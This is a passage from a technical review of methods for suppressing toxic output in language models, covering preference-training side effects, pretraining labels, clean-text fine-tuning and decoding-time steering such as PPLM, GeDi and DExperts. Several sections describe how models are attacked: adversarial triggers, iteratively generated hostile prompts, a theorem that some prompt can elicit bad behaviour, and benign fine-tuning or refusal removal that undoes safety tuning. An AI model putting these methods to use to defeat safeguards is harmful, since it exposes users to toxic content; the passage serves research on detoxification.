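The amount of information the label provides also varies between prompts. In the invented example of "he grabbed", 48 per cent of the continuations were harmless, so the label "non-toxic" would provide 0.73 nats. After the opening of a recipe, it would provide almost none. The average across prompts can therefore be low even if the label is very informative where toxicity is likely.

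A weak signal can add up over millions of texts, and Korbak and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can learn from it. They trained a small model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, marking each sentence at the start as "good" or "bad" according to a toxicity classifier. When prompted with only the "good" marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, which is 92 per cent lower than the 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. They chose the cut-off between good and bad by experiment, so there may have been more "bad" sentences than toxic ones, which would have made the "good" marker more informative.

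The argument also implies that suppressing an attribute should, in principle, damage fluency less than adding one. Removing toxicity means moving only 2.9 per cent of the probability, whereas making all text positive means moving half of it, so a perfectly detoxified model would be almost identical to the original. But this small change is hard to find, because a model without it still predicts clean text almost as well as a perfectly detoxified one.

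### What a good filter leaves behind

A filter that removes 90 per cent of a model's toxic continuations would cut a toxicity rate of 2.9 per cent to 0.29 per cent. By the worst-of-25 formula, 7 per cent of prompts would still produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. Removing 99 per cent would reduce that share to 0.7 per cent.

Seven per cent is the best case for a model that starts with a toxicity probability of 0.52, because it applies when every prompt is equally risky. If 52 per cent of prompts produced toxic text a fifth of the time and the rest never produced any, the same filter would leave toxic continuations for 21 per cent of prompts.

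A filter also removes some clean text, and because toxicity is rare, clean text can be most of what it removes. If a filter catches 90 per cent of toxic continuations and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of clean ones, about 65 per cent of the texts it rejects are clean. For a sentiment filter, with texts split evenly between positive and negative, the same error rates would make only 5 per cent of the rejected texts mistakes. A developer trying to suppress a common attribute therefore wouldn't face this part of the difficulty.

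Filtering can leave unwanted text behind for attributes other than toxicity too. If a model writes negative text half the time, and a filter removes 90 per cent of that text and no positive text, 91 per cent of prompts would still produce at least one negative text among 25 outputs.

### Where the probability goes

A developer can train the model to make unwanted text less probable instead of filtering. Other text must then become more probable, but a negative example doesn't specify which text.

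A language model first gives each token a score, z, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Ordinary training on a token raises its score relative to the others by reducing the penalty −log p, where p is the token's probability. The simplest way to suppress a token is to train the model to increase that penalty instead. Ren and Sutherland show that, if training changes only the model's final layer, one such step of size h adds h × pᵢ to the score of each token i, where pᵢ is that token's probability. The step also subtracts h from the unwanted token's score, which therefore falls overall. Among the other tokens, the most probable one gets the largest boost, whether or not it is a good choice.

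Suppose a model has to continue "The film was" and gives "good" a probability of 70 per cent, "slow" 25 per cent and "trash" 5 per cent. With h = 1, pushing down "trash" or "good" has these effects:

| Next word | At the start | After pushing down "trash" once | After pushing down "trash" three times | After pushing down "good" once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 70% | 81% | 95% | 58% |
| slow | 25% | 18% | 5% | 36% |
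| trash | 5% | 1.1% | 0.03% | 6% |

Pushing down "trash" makes it less likely, but it also takes probability from "slow", an inoffensive word, and gives it to "good". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in this simple setting, the unwanted token always loses probability and the most probable of the other tokens always gains. What happens to the rest depends on the starting probabilities. If all the tokens are equally probable, the lost probability spreads evenly. The squeeze is worst when the model already strongly favours one token and the unwanted token is already unlikely. Pushing down a likely token, such as "good" in the last column, does much less harm because its probability goes to the alternatives.

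When a model learns to imitate a token, the pressure on that token's score shrinks as its probability approaches 1. When the sign is reversed to suppress a token, the pressure grows towards its maximum as the probability approaches zero. Wick and colleagues point out that subtracting the log-likelihood of bad text gives an objective with no lower limit. Halving a probability earns the same reward whether it starts at 5 per cent or at one in a million, so training can keep changing the distribution long after the unwanted token has practically disappeared. The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), avoids this because it flattens out as p approaches zero.

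Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, as did every other type of answer the researchers tracked. The lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely under the model. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of a sequence made up of those tokens rose from −113 to −63.

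Suppressing one fault could cause another by sharpening the model's distribution. In the film example, nucleus sampling at 90 per cent initially chooses between "good" and "slow". After three steps against "trash", "good" alone has more than 90 per cent, so nucleus sampling always picks it and behaves like greedy decoding, which is prone to loops. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a sharper distribution could explain some of the repeated phrases in models trained on preferences. The mechanism is plausible, but their probability measurements support the sharpening more directly than the link to repetition.

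To weaken the squeeze, Ren and Sutherland trained the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before starting DPO. This made the rejected answers reasonably probable before DPO began to push them down. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a normally trained model in 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge, and in 60 per cent with Claude. Ren and Sutherland also report fewer repetitive answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have a low probability, rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that reversed training steps are also used in methods for making models forget data and in some forms of reinforcement learning.

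If this account is right, negative examples should work better against repetition than against toxicity. A toxic continuation is usually unlikely to begin with, so pushing it down risks a squeeze. But a word in a loop is usually the model's most probable choice, so pushing it down frees probability for the alternatives, as with "good".

### When the preferred answer falls too

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a related problem they call likelihood displacement. Preference training rewards only the gap in probability between two answers, so it can succeed while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that mean the same as the preferred one, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to something much worse.

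They showed this by training a model, in each run, on one statement with a preferred and a rejected single-word response. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and scores each token by comparing this list with a similar one for the token. Suppose only one number matters, the degree of agreement, and it is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" increases this number for the text, because "No" is less negative than "Never". This raises the score of "Yes" by the size of the increase, lowers "No" by the same amount and lowers "Never" by twice as much.

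If the probabilities start at 5 per cent for "Yes", 85 per cent for "No" and 10 per cent for "Never", a move of 2 changes them to 76, 24 and 0.4 per cent. The training has achieved its objective, because "No" has gone from 8.5 to 63 times as probable as "Never". However, the model now usually answers "Yes".

The same thing happened in a more realistic test, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that already had safety training, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The researchers trace the problem to pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers have similar internal representations. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an ordinary imitation term to the loss.

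The analysis assumes that training can adjust each internal representation freely. Real training can't, but the similarity measure derived from the analysis still identified the harmful pairs in practice. For toxicity, the result suggests that pairs of texts that differ only in one offensive word may be the most likely to cause displacement, even though they look like ideal training data because they isolate the attribute.

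### Lowering a probability without removing it

The last argument concerns toxic text that suppression has made very unlikely but hasn't eliminated. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

p(text) = α × p_bad(text) + (1 − α) × p_good(text)

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before the model has read any prompt. Training can make α very small, but a prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of one part raises that part's weight, just as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis under Bayes' rule. The main theorem of Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, is that as long as α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. The prompt length that guarantees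 this grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so a large reduction in α increases that length only modestly.

The theorem requires a model to have a bad part that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. This part must also stay distinguishable from the good part, by at least a fixed average amount per sentence, however much text has gone before. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every toxic sentence is possible, but this doesn't mean that a model contains a persistently toxic part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a part from a real model, so they used a version of Llama 2 trained to behave badly as a stand-in. Its behaviour was consistent with the theory.

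The theorem also doesn't establish how often ordinary users write such prompts, and it applies only to the model itself, not to a separate filter that can withhold an answer. Still, everyday text can shift a model's behaviour more mildly, as the web prompts did to CTRL with its Wikipedia label.

The mathematics applies to good behaviour as well as bad. If we swap the two parts, the same reasoning shows that a mostly rude model with a small, distinct polite part has prompts that make it polite. Promotion and suppression differ here because a developer who wants politeness needs only one context that reliably produces it, while a developer who wants no toxicity needs every context to be free of it.

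## Experiments with labels and with clean text

Labelling the training texts and training further on clean text both change the training data but not the learning procedure. In the first large comparison, on GPT-2 in 2020, further training on clean text halved the toxicity score, while labelling barely changed it. In 2023, labelling individual sentences cut average toxicity by 92 per cent in a model trained from scratch, so labelling may have failed in 2020 because of how the researchers applied the label.

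### How CTRL's labels work

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 GB of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news sites and 45 Reddit forums. They cut the text into sequences of a few hundred tokens and put a label for the source at the start of each. The model learned to predict each token from the label, c, and the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

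The rest of the training is standard. The label is one more token of context, and the model learns to use it only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

CTRL's labels took little work to collect because the texts already came with them, in the form of a forum's name, a web address or a star rating. Dathathri and colleagues counted about 50 of them and got positive text from CTRL by combining the Reviews label with a high rating. Web pages don't come with a toxicity rating, so a developer who wants a toxicity label has to make one with a classifier. CTRL's labels all name kinds of text to produce, not kinds to avoid.

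### How clean-text training works

Clean-text training (DAPT) uses the same penalty, −log p, as the original training, so it accounts for toxicity only in the choice of texts. Gehman and colleagues scored documents from OpenWebText with Perspective and kept the least toxic 2 per cent, none of which scored above 0.032. They trained GPT-2 on these documents for three passes. For comparison, they trained another copy on the most toxic 2 per cent, which averaged 0.59.

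The label experiment used a random sample of about the same size, roughly 150,000 documents. The researchers put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker in front of each document, trained GPT-2 further, and then put the non-toxic marker in front of every prompt. About 2 per cent of OpenWebText is toxic, so with a cut-off of 0.5, about 3,000 documents in the sample would have had the toxic marker.

The two experiments differ in data as well as method. The clean-text model was trained only on the mildest documents, while the labelled model was trained on the ordinary mix, which included insults.

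### Six methods on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues compared these three models with three methods that don't change GPT-2's weights. A word filter gives a probability of zero to any token that would complete a word on a public list of swear words and slurs. Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic and non-toxic text, and raises the scores of the non-toxic ones by the same amount in every context. PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text.

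| Method | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity label | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 18.9 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.48 | – |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 19.0 |
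| Clean-text training | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 18.6 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Toxic-text training | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 18.5 |

The word filter did little, even though Perspective responds strongly to swear words. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, quote a sentence such a filter misses: "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". They also point out that a filter makes perplexity infinite, because it gives some real words a probability of zero.

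PPLM's lead over clean text is uncertain. PPLM scored 0.17 with ten continuations per prompt, while clean text scored 0.23 with 25. With 25 continuations, PPLM's score would rise to 0.37 if every prompt were equally risky, and by less if the risk were concentrated on certain prompts. The clean-text score falls between 0.17 and 0.37. Gehman and colleagues also ran PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2 and with a different sampling method. They used only 10,000 prompts because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone.

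For 327 prompts, about 0.3 per cent of the benchmark, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. PPLM ran on only a tenth of the prompts, so this count either excludes PPLM or is too low. The test is also severe, because a method could make toxic continuations several times rarer and still produce at least one in 25 attempts. All five unmodified models failed this test on 1,225 "challenging" prompts, at least a tenth of which came from unreliable news sites or from Reddit forums that had been banned or restricted.

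Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorized toxic text, or that toxic examples stand out in training and are harder to unlearn. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that 150,000 documents were too few.

### Promotion and suppression with the same method

Gehman and colleagues trained two copies of the same model by the same method on the same number of documents, one on clean text to suppress toxicity and one on toxic text to promote it. This makes the comparison between them unusually direct.

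Without a prompt, every continuation starts from the same point, so the worst-of-25 formula needs no assumption about differences between prompts. It implies that 1.6 per cent of unmodified GPT-2's continuations were toxic. Training on toxic text raised this rate to 10 per cent, about six times the original, and training on clean text lowered it to 0.4 per cent, about a quarter of the original.

On non-toxic prompts, if we assume equal risk, promotion multiplied the rate by 2.2 and suppression divided it by 2.5. By ratio, suppression was therefore slightly stronger in this setting and somewhat weaker in the other. Promotion also had the stronger training material, because the toxic documents differed from ordinary web text far more than the clean ones did. This comparison gives little support for the idea that training moves a model towards an attribute more easily than away from it. The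 goals still differ, because suppression aims for a toxicity probability near zero, and 0.23 is far from that.

The perplexity results fit the theoretical argument that likelihood training puts little pressure on a model to remove toxicity. On non-toxic web text, the model trained on toxic documents had a perplexity of 20.78 and the model trained on clean ones had 20.79, even though the first was several times more toxic.

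### Labels from the start of training

Korbak and colleagues added labels during pretraining rather than after it. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and used Detoxify to score every sentence. They compared ordinary training with five objectives that use these scores. To check what each model had learned about language, they trained it further on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

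| Objective | What happens to a sentence with a bad score | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The model imitates it | 72.1 |
| Sentence labels | The model imitates it after a "bad" marker | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Training skips the whole document if its average score is bad | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | Training makes its tokens less probable | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The model imitates it less if its score is worse than expected | 66.0 |
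| Reward-weighted regression | The model imitates it with a lower weight | 58.2 |

To test toxicity, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 unprompted texts from each model and averaged their Detoxify scores. Training with sentence labels gave the lowest average, 92 per cent below ordinary training, and filtering came second. The model trained on filtered data went through the remaining documents more than once so it would train on as many tokens as the others.

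The two weighted methods reduced toxicity only slightly. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(−s/β), where s is the sentence's toxicity score and Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 for this task. Even a sentence with a score of 1 therefore keeps 37 per cent of the weight of a clean one, so the model still learns to imitate it.

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models with hostile prompts. They had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write sentence openings likely to draw an offensive reply, and fed the most successful ones back to it as examples for ten rounds. The worst prompt found for each model produced an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the labelled model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. However, the average score kept rising from round to round for every training objective,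 so a more persistent attacker would probably have found worse prompts.

Unlikelihood training was the most robust against these prompts but did very badly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The labelled model did slightly better than the ordinary one on that test. The unlikelihood and weighted models also repeated words within a text slightly more than the ordinary model did. Labels and filtering instead made the texts somewhat less varied overall. Korbak and colleagues describe none of these changes as severe.

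Sentence labels were therefore effective and did little harm to the model's abilities. They require a classifier to score the whole training set, but Korbak and colleagues argue that this takes little compute compared with pretraining. Korbak and colleagues add that the developers of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, got good results on toxicity after labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

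To test whether it matters when labels are introduced, Korbak and colleagues trained two models in the ordinary way, one for half of the tokens and the other for nine tenths, and then switched to labels. Both models ended up more toxic than one trained with labels throughout. The researchers give exact scores for a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, where lower is better: 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth.

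### Why labels failed in 2020 and worked in 2023

The two experiments differ in their tests, their training and their labels, and the published results rule out some explanations better than others.

The absence of prompts in Korbak and colleagues' main test explains little of the difference between their result and Gehman and colleagues', although prompts can weaken a label. Gehman and colleagues' label did little even without a prompt. Toxicity probability fell only from 0.33 to 0.26, which corresponds to about a quarter fewer toxic continuations, far short of a 92 per cent fall. Korbak and colleagues' labels also still worked against hostile prompts.

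Using an average score rather than a worst-of-25 score doesn't explain the gap between the two results either. Gehman and colleagues' results still show a reduction of only a quarter when converted to a rate per continuation, and Korbak and colleagues found roughly tenfold reductions on worst-case measures too.

Using labels from the start of training clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show why. A model that gets labels late also gets fewer of them, so the benefit could come from the early start, the larger number of labels, or both. Korbak and colleagues report that the method also works well in fine-tuning.

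Too little text probably wasn't the main problem in the 2020 experiment. OpenWebText documents average roughly 1,000 tokens, so three passes over 150,000 of them come to about 450 million tokens, if the documents weren't truncated. Korbak and colleagues' shortest period of late labelling was about 300 million tokens. A newly added label does need time to work, though. When they added the markers to a finished model, safety and ability both dropped notably during the first 100 million tokens.

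Finer labels are a plausible explanation. A long article that contains one insult may still be labeled "non-toxic", and the model then learns that insults can follow that label. Labeling each sentence marks the insult itself. Korbak and colleagues write that labels worked "substantially better" on sentences than on whole documents, but they don't publish the comparison.

The cut-off may matter as much. Gehman and colleagues counted text as toxic from a score of 0.5. Korbak and colleagues tried several cut-offs and chose 0.00056, so even a sentence with a Detoxify probability of 0.1 per cent was labelled "bad". Many such sentences would not seem toxic to a reader. If, hypothetically, a third of sentences were labelled "bad", the "good" marker would carry 0.41 nats of information per sentence, compared with about 0.02 per document for a "non-toxic" marker when 2 per cent of documents are toxic.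 A strict cut-off could therefore have removed much of the weakness that theory predicts for such labels.

The difference in classifiers is the hardest to assess. The 2020 group used Perspective both to label its training text and to score its results, and the 2023 group used Detoxify for both. Each result may therefore partly reflect how well the model learned scoring patterns particular to its classifier. Neither group repeated its experiment with the other's classifier.

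### Clean-text training on larger models

Wang and colleagues tested clean-text training on five models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same collection of text. Before detoxification, the toxicity probability on the full set of RealToxicityPrompts was 57 per cent for the smallest model and 59 per cent for the largest. They conclude that toxicity comes from the data and not from a model's size.

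Training on non-toxic text reduced toxicity less in the largest model than in the smallest. After three passes over non-toxic web documents, toxicity probability fell to 37 per cent for the smallest model but only to 49 per cent for the largest. If every prompt were equally risky, this would mean 45 per cent fewer toxic continuations from the smallest model and 24 per cent fewer from the largest. The training also harmed the largest model's text prediction more, raising its perplexity from 6.3 to 7.3, compared with a rise from 17.8 to 18.0 for the smallest.

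Wang and colleagues got better results by training each model on its own output. They had the model write documents without a prompt, then continue the opening halves of the least toxic ones. They trained it on the half of the results that Perspective scored as least toxic. This lowered toxicity probability to 30 per cent for the smallest model and 43 per cent for the largest, with a third as many documents as the web-text method. They suggest that a model's own text better covers what it is likely to write than web documents do.

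More training made the largest model less toxic but also less accurate. Five passes instead of three lowered its toxicity probability from 43 to 39 per cent, but its average accuracy on nine other tasks, originally 64.6 per cent, dropped to 58.8 per cent. Doubling the amount of self-written text gave a toxicity probability of 41 per cent and an accuracy of 62.0 per cent. Training only small added layers, with the original weights frozen, also gave a toxicity probability of 41 per cent and kept accuracy at 63.3 per cent.

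These results suggest that suppressing an attribute by training on clean text gets harder as models grow, at least with a fixed amount of training. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether promoting an attribute also gets harder, so the difficulty may not be specific to suppression. A larger model may change less when it is trained on the same few documents.

Wang and colleagues also found that training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that annotators had marked as non-toxic in a moderation dataset raised its toxicity probability from 59 to 61 per cent. They attribute this to the comments' average toxicity score, which was much higher than that of the self-written text. The method's effect depends on how the selected text compares with what the model already writes, and a comment that is acceptable in an online argument can still be ruder than the model's usual output.

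### Harmless training that raises toxicity

Developers usually tune today's assistants to reduce toxicity before anyone adapts them further. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested how training an open model on ordinary material affects that reduction. They used Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers on tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, which contains no intentionally toxic text. They trained for one pass over this data on a single graphics processor in Google's Colab service, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by training only a small number of added parameters.

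They tested each model on 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts, another thousand came from the same benchmark and had high severe-toxicity scores, and the rest concerned race, gender, age and religion. Each model generated its most probable continuation of up to 50 tokens, which a hate-speech classifier then classified. The figures are therefore rates per continuation and are not directly comparable to scores for the worst of 25 continuations.

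| Model | Toxic outputs before the developer's tuning | After the developer's tuning | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning had reduced toxicity in all four models whose pre-tuning versions are public. Further tuning on Dolly then raised toxicity in five of the six models, and in Gemma-2-2B it reversed nearly all of the earlier reduction. Much of the increase came from the severely toxic prompts. On the random sample, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.5 per cent measured before its developer's tuning.

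A natural interpretation is that the developers' tuning had suppressed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and that unrelated training weakened that suppression. Gemma-2B doesn't quite fit, because it ended up more toxic than before any tuning. Training on Dolly, which teaches models to follow instructions, may have made the model more likely to continue an abusive sentence as written. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test whether the same training would erase an attribute a developer had added, such as a cheerful tone, so the result may reflect how easily any tuned behaviour fades.

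Toxicity was hard to predict in the models that other developers had adapted and published. A version of Llama-2-7B with its refusals removed produced toxic text for 10 per cent of prompts, but a similar version of Gemma-2-2B did so for only 0.8 per cent, so removing a model's refusals is evidently not the same as making it toxic.

### Rewriting the training text

Filtering out a toxic document also discards any useful content in it. *Detoxification for LLM* tries to keep that content. It has a model with 3 billion parameters rewrite each toxic passage, while a smaller model trained on toxic text identifies the words to make less likely. The method generates several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

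The researchers applied this to a collection of hate speech, trained GPT-2 XL on the rewritten passages, and had it continue statements from ToxiGen, the dataset about minority groups. Toxicity probability over 25 continuations fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the kinds of hate speech the collection covered, and from 0.40 to 0.19 for hostility towards disabled people, which it did not cover. The paper's abstract gives the first reduction as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the best competing methods' score, not the unmodified model's. For three models with about 7 billion parameters, toxicity probability on the covered kinds also fell, to between 0.13 and 0.16.

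On its own, asking for a rewrite lowered toxicity probability only to 0.48. Adding the small toxic model lowered it to 0.26. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' experience that clean-text training depends heavily on how clean the text is.

Perplexity rose considerably, from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT-2 XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B, although accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only slightly. Diversity (dist-3) across the 25 continuations dropped by about half in both models. That drop also makes the toxicity results look better than they are. When a model's 25 continuations of a prompt resemble one another, they are effectively fewer samples, so the chance that at least one is toxic falls even if the average rate stays the same.

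Some of the benefit may also come from further training on almost any mild text. *UniDetox* (2025) used GPT-2 XL to generate detoxifying texts and trained OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B on them. Toxicity fell in all three models without any adjustment for each one. But training on ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also made the models less toxic. A fair test of rewriting would therefore compare rewritten text with ordinary text of the same length and style, which *Detoxification for LLM* doesn't do.

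The argument for cleaning the training data is that a model can't repeat what it never learned. *Detoxification for LLM* makes this argument but trains only models that had already been pretrained on toxic text. Korbak and colleagues' filtered model is a closer test because it was trained from scratch. It was still more toxic than the model whose training data kept the toxic sentences, with a "bad" marker in front of them.

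## Experiments that steer during generation

Clean-text training gives a model more text to imitate, while steering during generation can also use toxic text as an example of what to avoid. Researchers can therefore test whether wanted or unwanted examples have more effect. In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues found that unwanted examples mattered far more for suppressing toxicity, while wanted examples mattered more for promoting positive sentiment.

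### PPLM and the classifier's gradient

PPLM combines an unmodified language model with a small attribute classifier. For every token it has processed, a model such as GPT-2 stores lists of numbers that it uses to predict later tokens. Dathathri and colleagues call these numbers the history, H, and PPLM adjusts them before each new token. The adjustment, ΔH, starts at zero and grows in small steps:

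ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(attribute | H + ΔH), the direction in which a small change to the history would most raise the classifier's score. The step size is α, and dividing by the gradient's length raised to a power γ keeps the steps from varying too much. After 3 to 10 steps, PPLM recomputes the next-token probabilities, draws a token and repeats the process for the next one. To suppress toxicity, it uses a toxicity classifier and moves in the opposite direction.

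Following the classifier alone would soon lead to nonsense that happens to score well. PPLM therefore adds a KL penalty, which keeps the adjusted predictions close to the original ones. It also blends the adjusted probability of each token, p̃, with the original, p:

new probability ∝ p̃^0.9 × p^0.1

The exponent is typically 0.9, and values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. The classifier can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters.

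PPLM can also generate several texts and keep the one that scores best. Human raters judged that 19 per cent of GPT-2's unsteered texts had the target sentiment. Steering raised this to 40 per cent, choosing among several unsteered texts raised it to 42 per cent, and doing both raised it to 74 per cent. For topics such as religion or computers, steering raised the share of texts on the target topic from 11 to 47 per cent, but choosing raised it only to 16 per cent. Dathathri and colleagues explain that choosing works better for sentiment because the unmodified model already produces the target sentiment fairly often.

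By that reasoning, choosing between samples should work very well against toxicity, because most samples are already clean. If 2.9 per cent of continuations are toxic and every prompt is equally risky, a perfect classifier that picked the cleaner of two samples would leave toxic text in 0.08 per cent of cases. Real classifiers make mistakes. Also, on a prompt that produces toxic text half the time, both samples would be toxic in a quarter of cases.

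Dathathri and colleagues also ran a small detoxification test. GPT-2 produced toxic text 10, 12 and 8 per cent of the time on three short prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group. With PPLM, the figures were 6, 4 and 10 per cent. They then tested adversarial triggers, which are strings of text optimized to make GPT-2 produce racist output, and PPLM cut the toxic share from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. PPLM was therefore very effective when most of the output was toxic, but its results were inconsistent when only about a tenth was. Three prompts are too few to conclude much about ordinary text.

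### GeDi and the comparison of two labels

GeDi steers a large model with a smaller conditional model, which has learned to write text after either a wanted or an unwanted label. Krause and colleagues found that conditional models trained on film reviews tended to turn prompts into film reviews when used to generate text directly. Generating text directly with only the wanted label also makes no use of what the smaller model has learned about unwanted text.

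GeDi instead uses the conditional model as a classifier. It computes how probable the text would be after each label and applies Bayes' rule. If the two labels are equally common, this gives:

p(wanted | text) = p(text | wanted) / (p(text | wanted) + p(text | unwanted))

The topic largely cancels out of this fraction. If "film" is equally probable after both labels, it gives no evidence for either, and the large model's own prediction decides whether the word appears. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's result, raised to a power ω:

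new p(token) ∝ p(token) × p(wanted | text so far + token)^ω

Liu and colleagues tested GeDi with the recommended ω of 30, which greatly amplifies small differences in how likely each token is to keep the text non-toxic. Suppose the text has a 55 per cent chance of being non-toxic with one token and a 45 per cent chance with another. An ω of 1 reduces the second token's probability relative to the first by about a fifth, while an ω of 30 reduces it by a factor of about 400.

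An ordinary classifier would have to score the text once for each of GPT-2's about 50,000 candidate tokens. The conditional model gives a probability to every next token at once, so GeDi needs only one pass for each label. This made it about 90 times faster than PPLM in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Krause and colleagues found that the detoxifying version cut texts short until they added a bias to correct it. Stopping early can keep a text from becoming toxic, but users don't want texts that end too soon.

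### One step of DExperts

DExperts combines its expert and anti-expert with the original model directly, without turning them into a classifier. At each step, all three models give every token a score, and DExperts combines the scores before applying softmax:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the original (base) model's score, z⁺ is the expert's score, z⁻ is the anti-expert's score, and α sets the steering strength. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity. The table shows one generation step for the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", using invented scores and a three-word vocabulary.

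| | her | his | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Expert's score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Anti-expert's score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New score with α = 2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Probability before steering | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Probability after steering | 6% | 75% | 19% |

The anti-expert assigns "her" a much higher probability than the expert does, so steering removes most of the probability of "her". The two models assign nearly the same probability to "the", so steering barely changes it. Patterns that the expert and the anti-expert share, such as a higher probability for words common in online comments, cancel out in the same way.

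Before combining the scores, DExperts removes every token that nucleus sampling from the base model would exclude. Steering can then shift probability among the plausible tokens that remain, but it can't introduce an implausible one, so it can't help when every plausible token leads to toxic text.

DExperts can work without an expert by using the base model in its place. The score becomes (1 + α)z − αz⁻, or three times the base score minus twice the anti-expert's when α is 2. In the example, this gives "her" 35 per cent, "his" 57 per cent and "the" 8 per cent. The probability of the harmless word "the" halves, much as the probability of harmless words fell in the squeezing effect, because an anti-expert indicates what to avoid but not what should replace it.

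### Wanted examples against unwanted ones

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts with GPT-2 Large, measuring toxicity on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sentiment on 5,000 neutral ones. The neutral prompts were those for which the unmodified model wrote positive and negative continuations about equally often. They also tested the expert and the anti-expert separately, so this is the closest available test of whether suppressing an attribute requires a different kind of training material than promoting one.

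The non-toxic expert alone lowered toxicity probability only from 0.520 to 0.464. The anti-expert alone lowered it to 0.191, and using both lowered it to 0.128. The positive expert alone raised the share of positive continuations from 50 to 80 per cent. Steering away from the negative anti-expert alone raised it only to 61 per cent, and using both raised it to 94 per cent.

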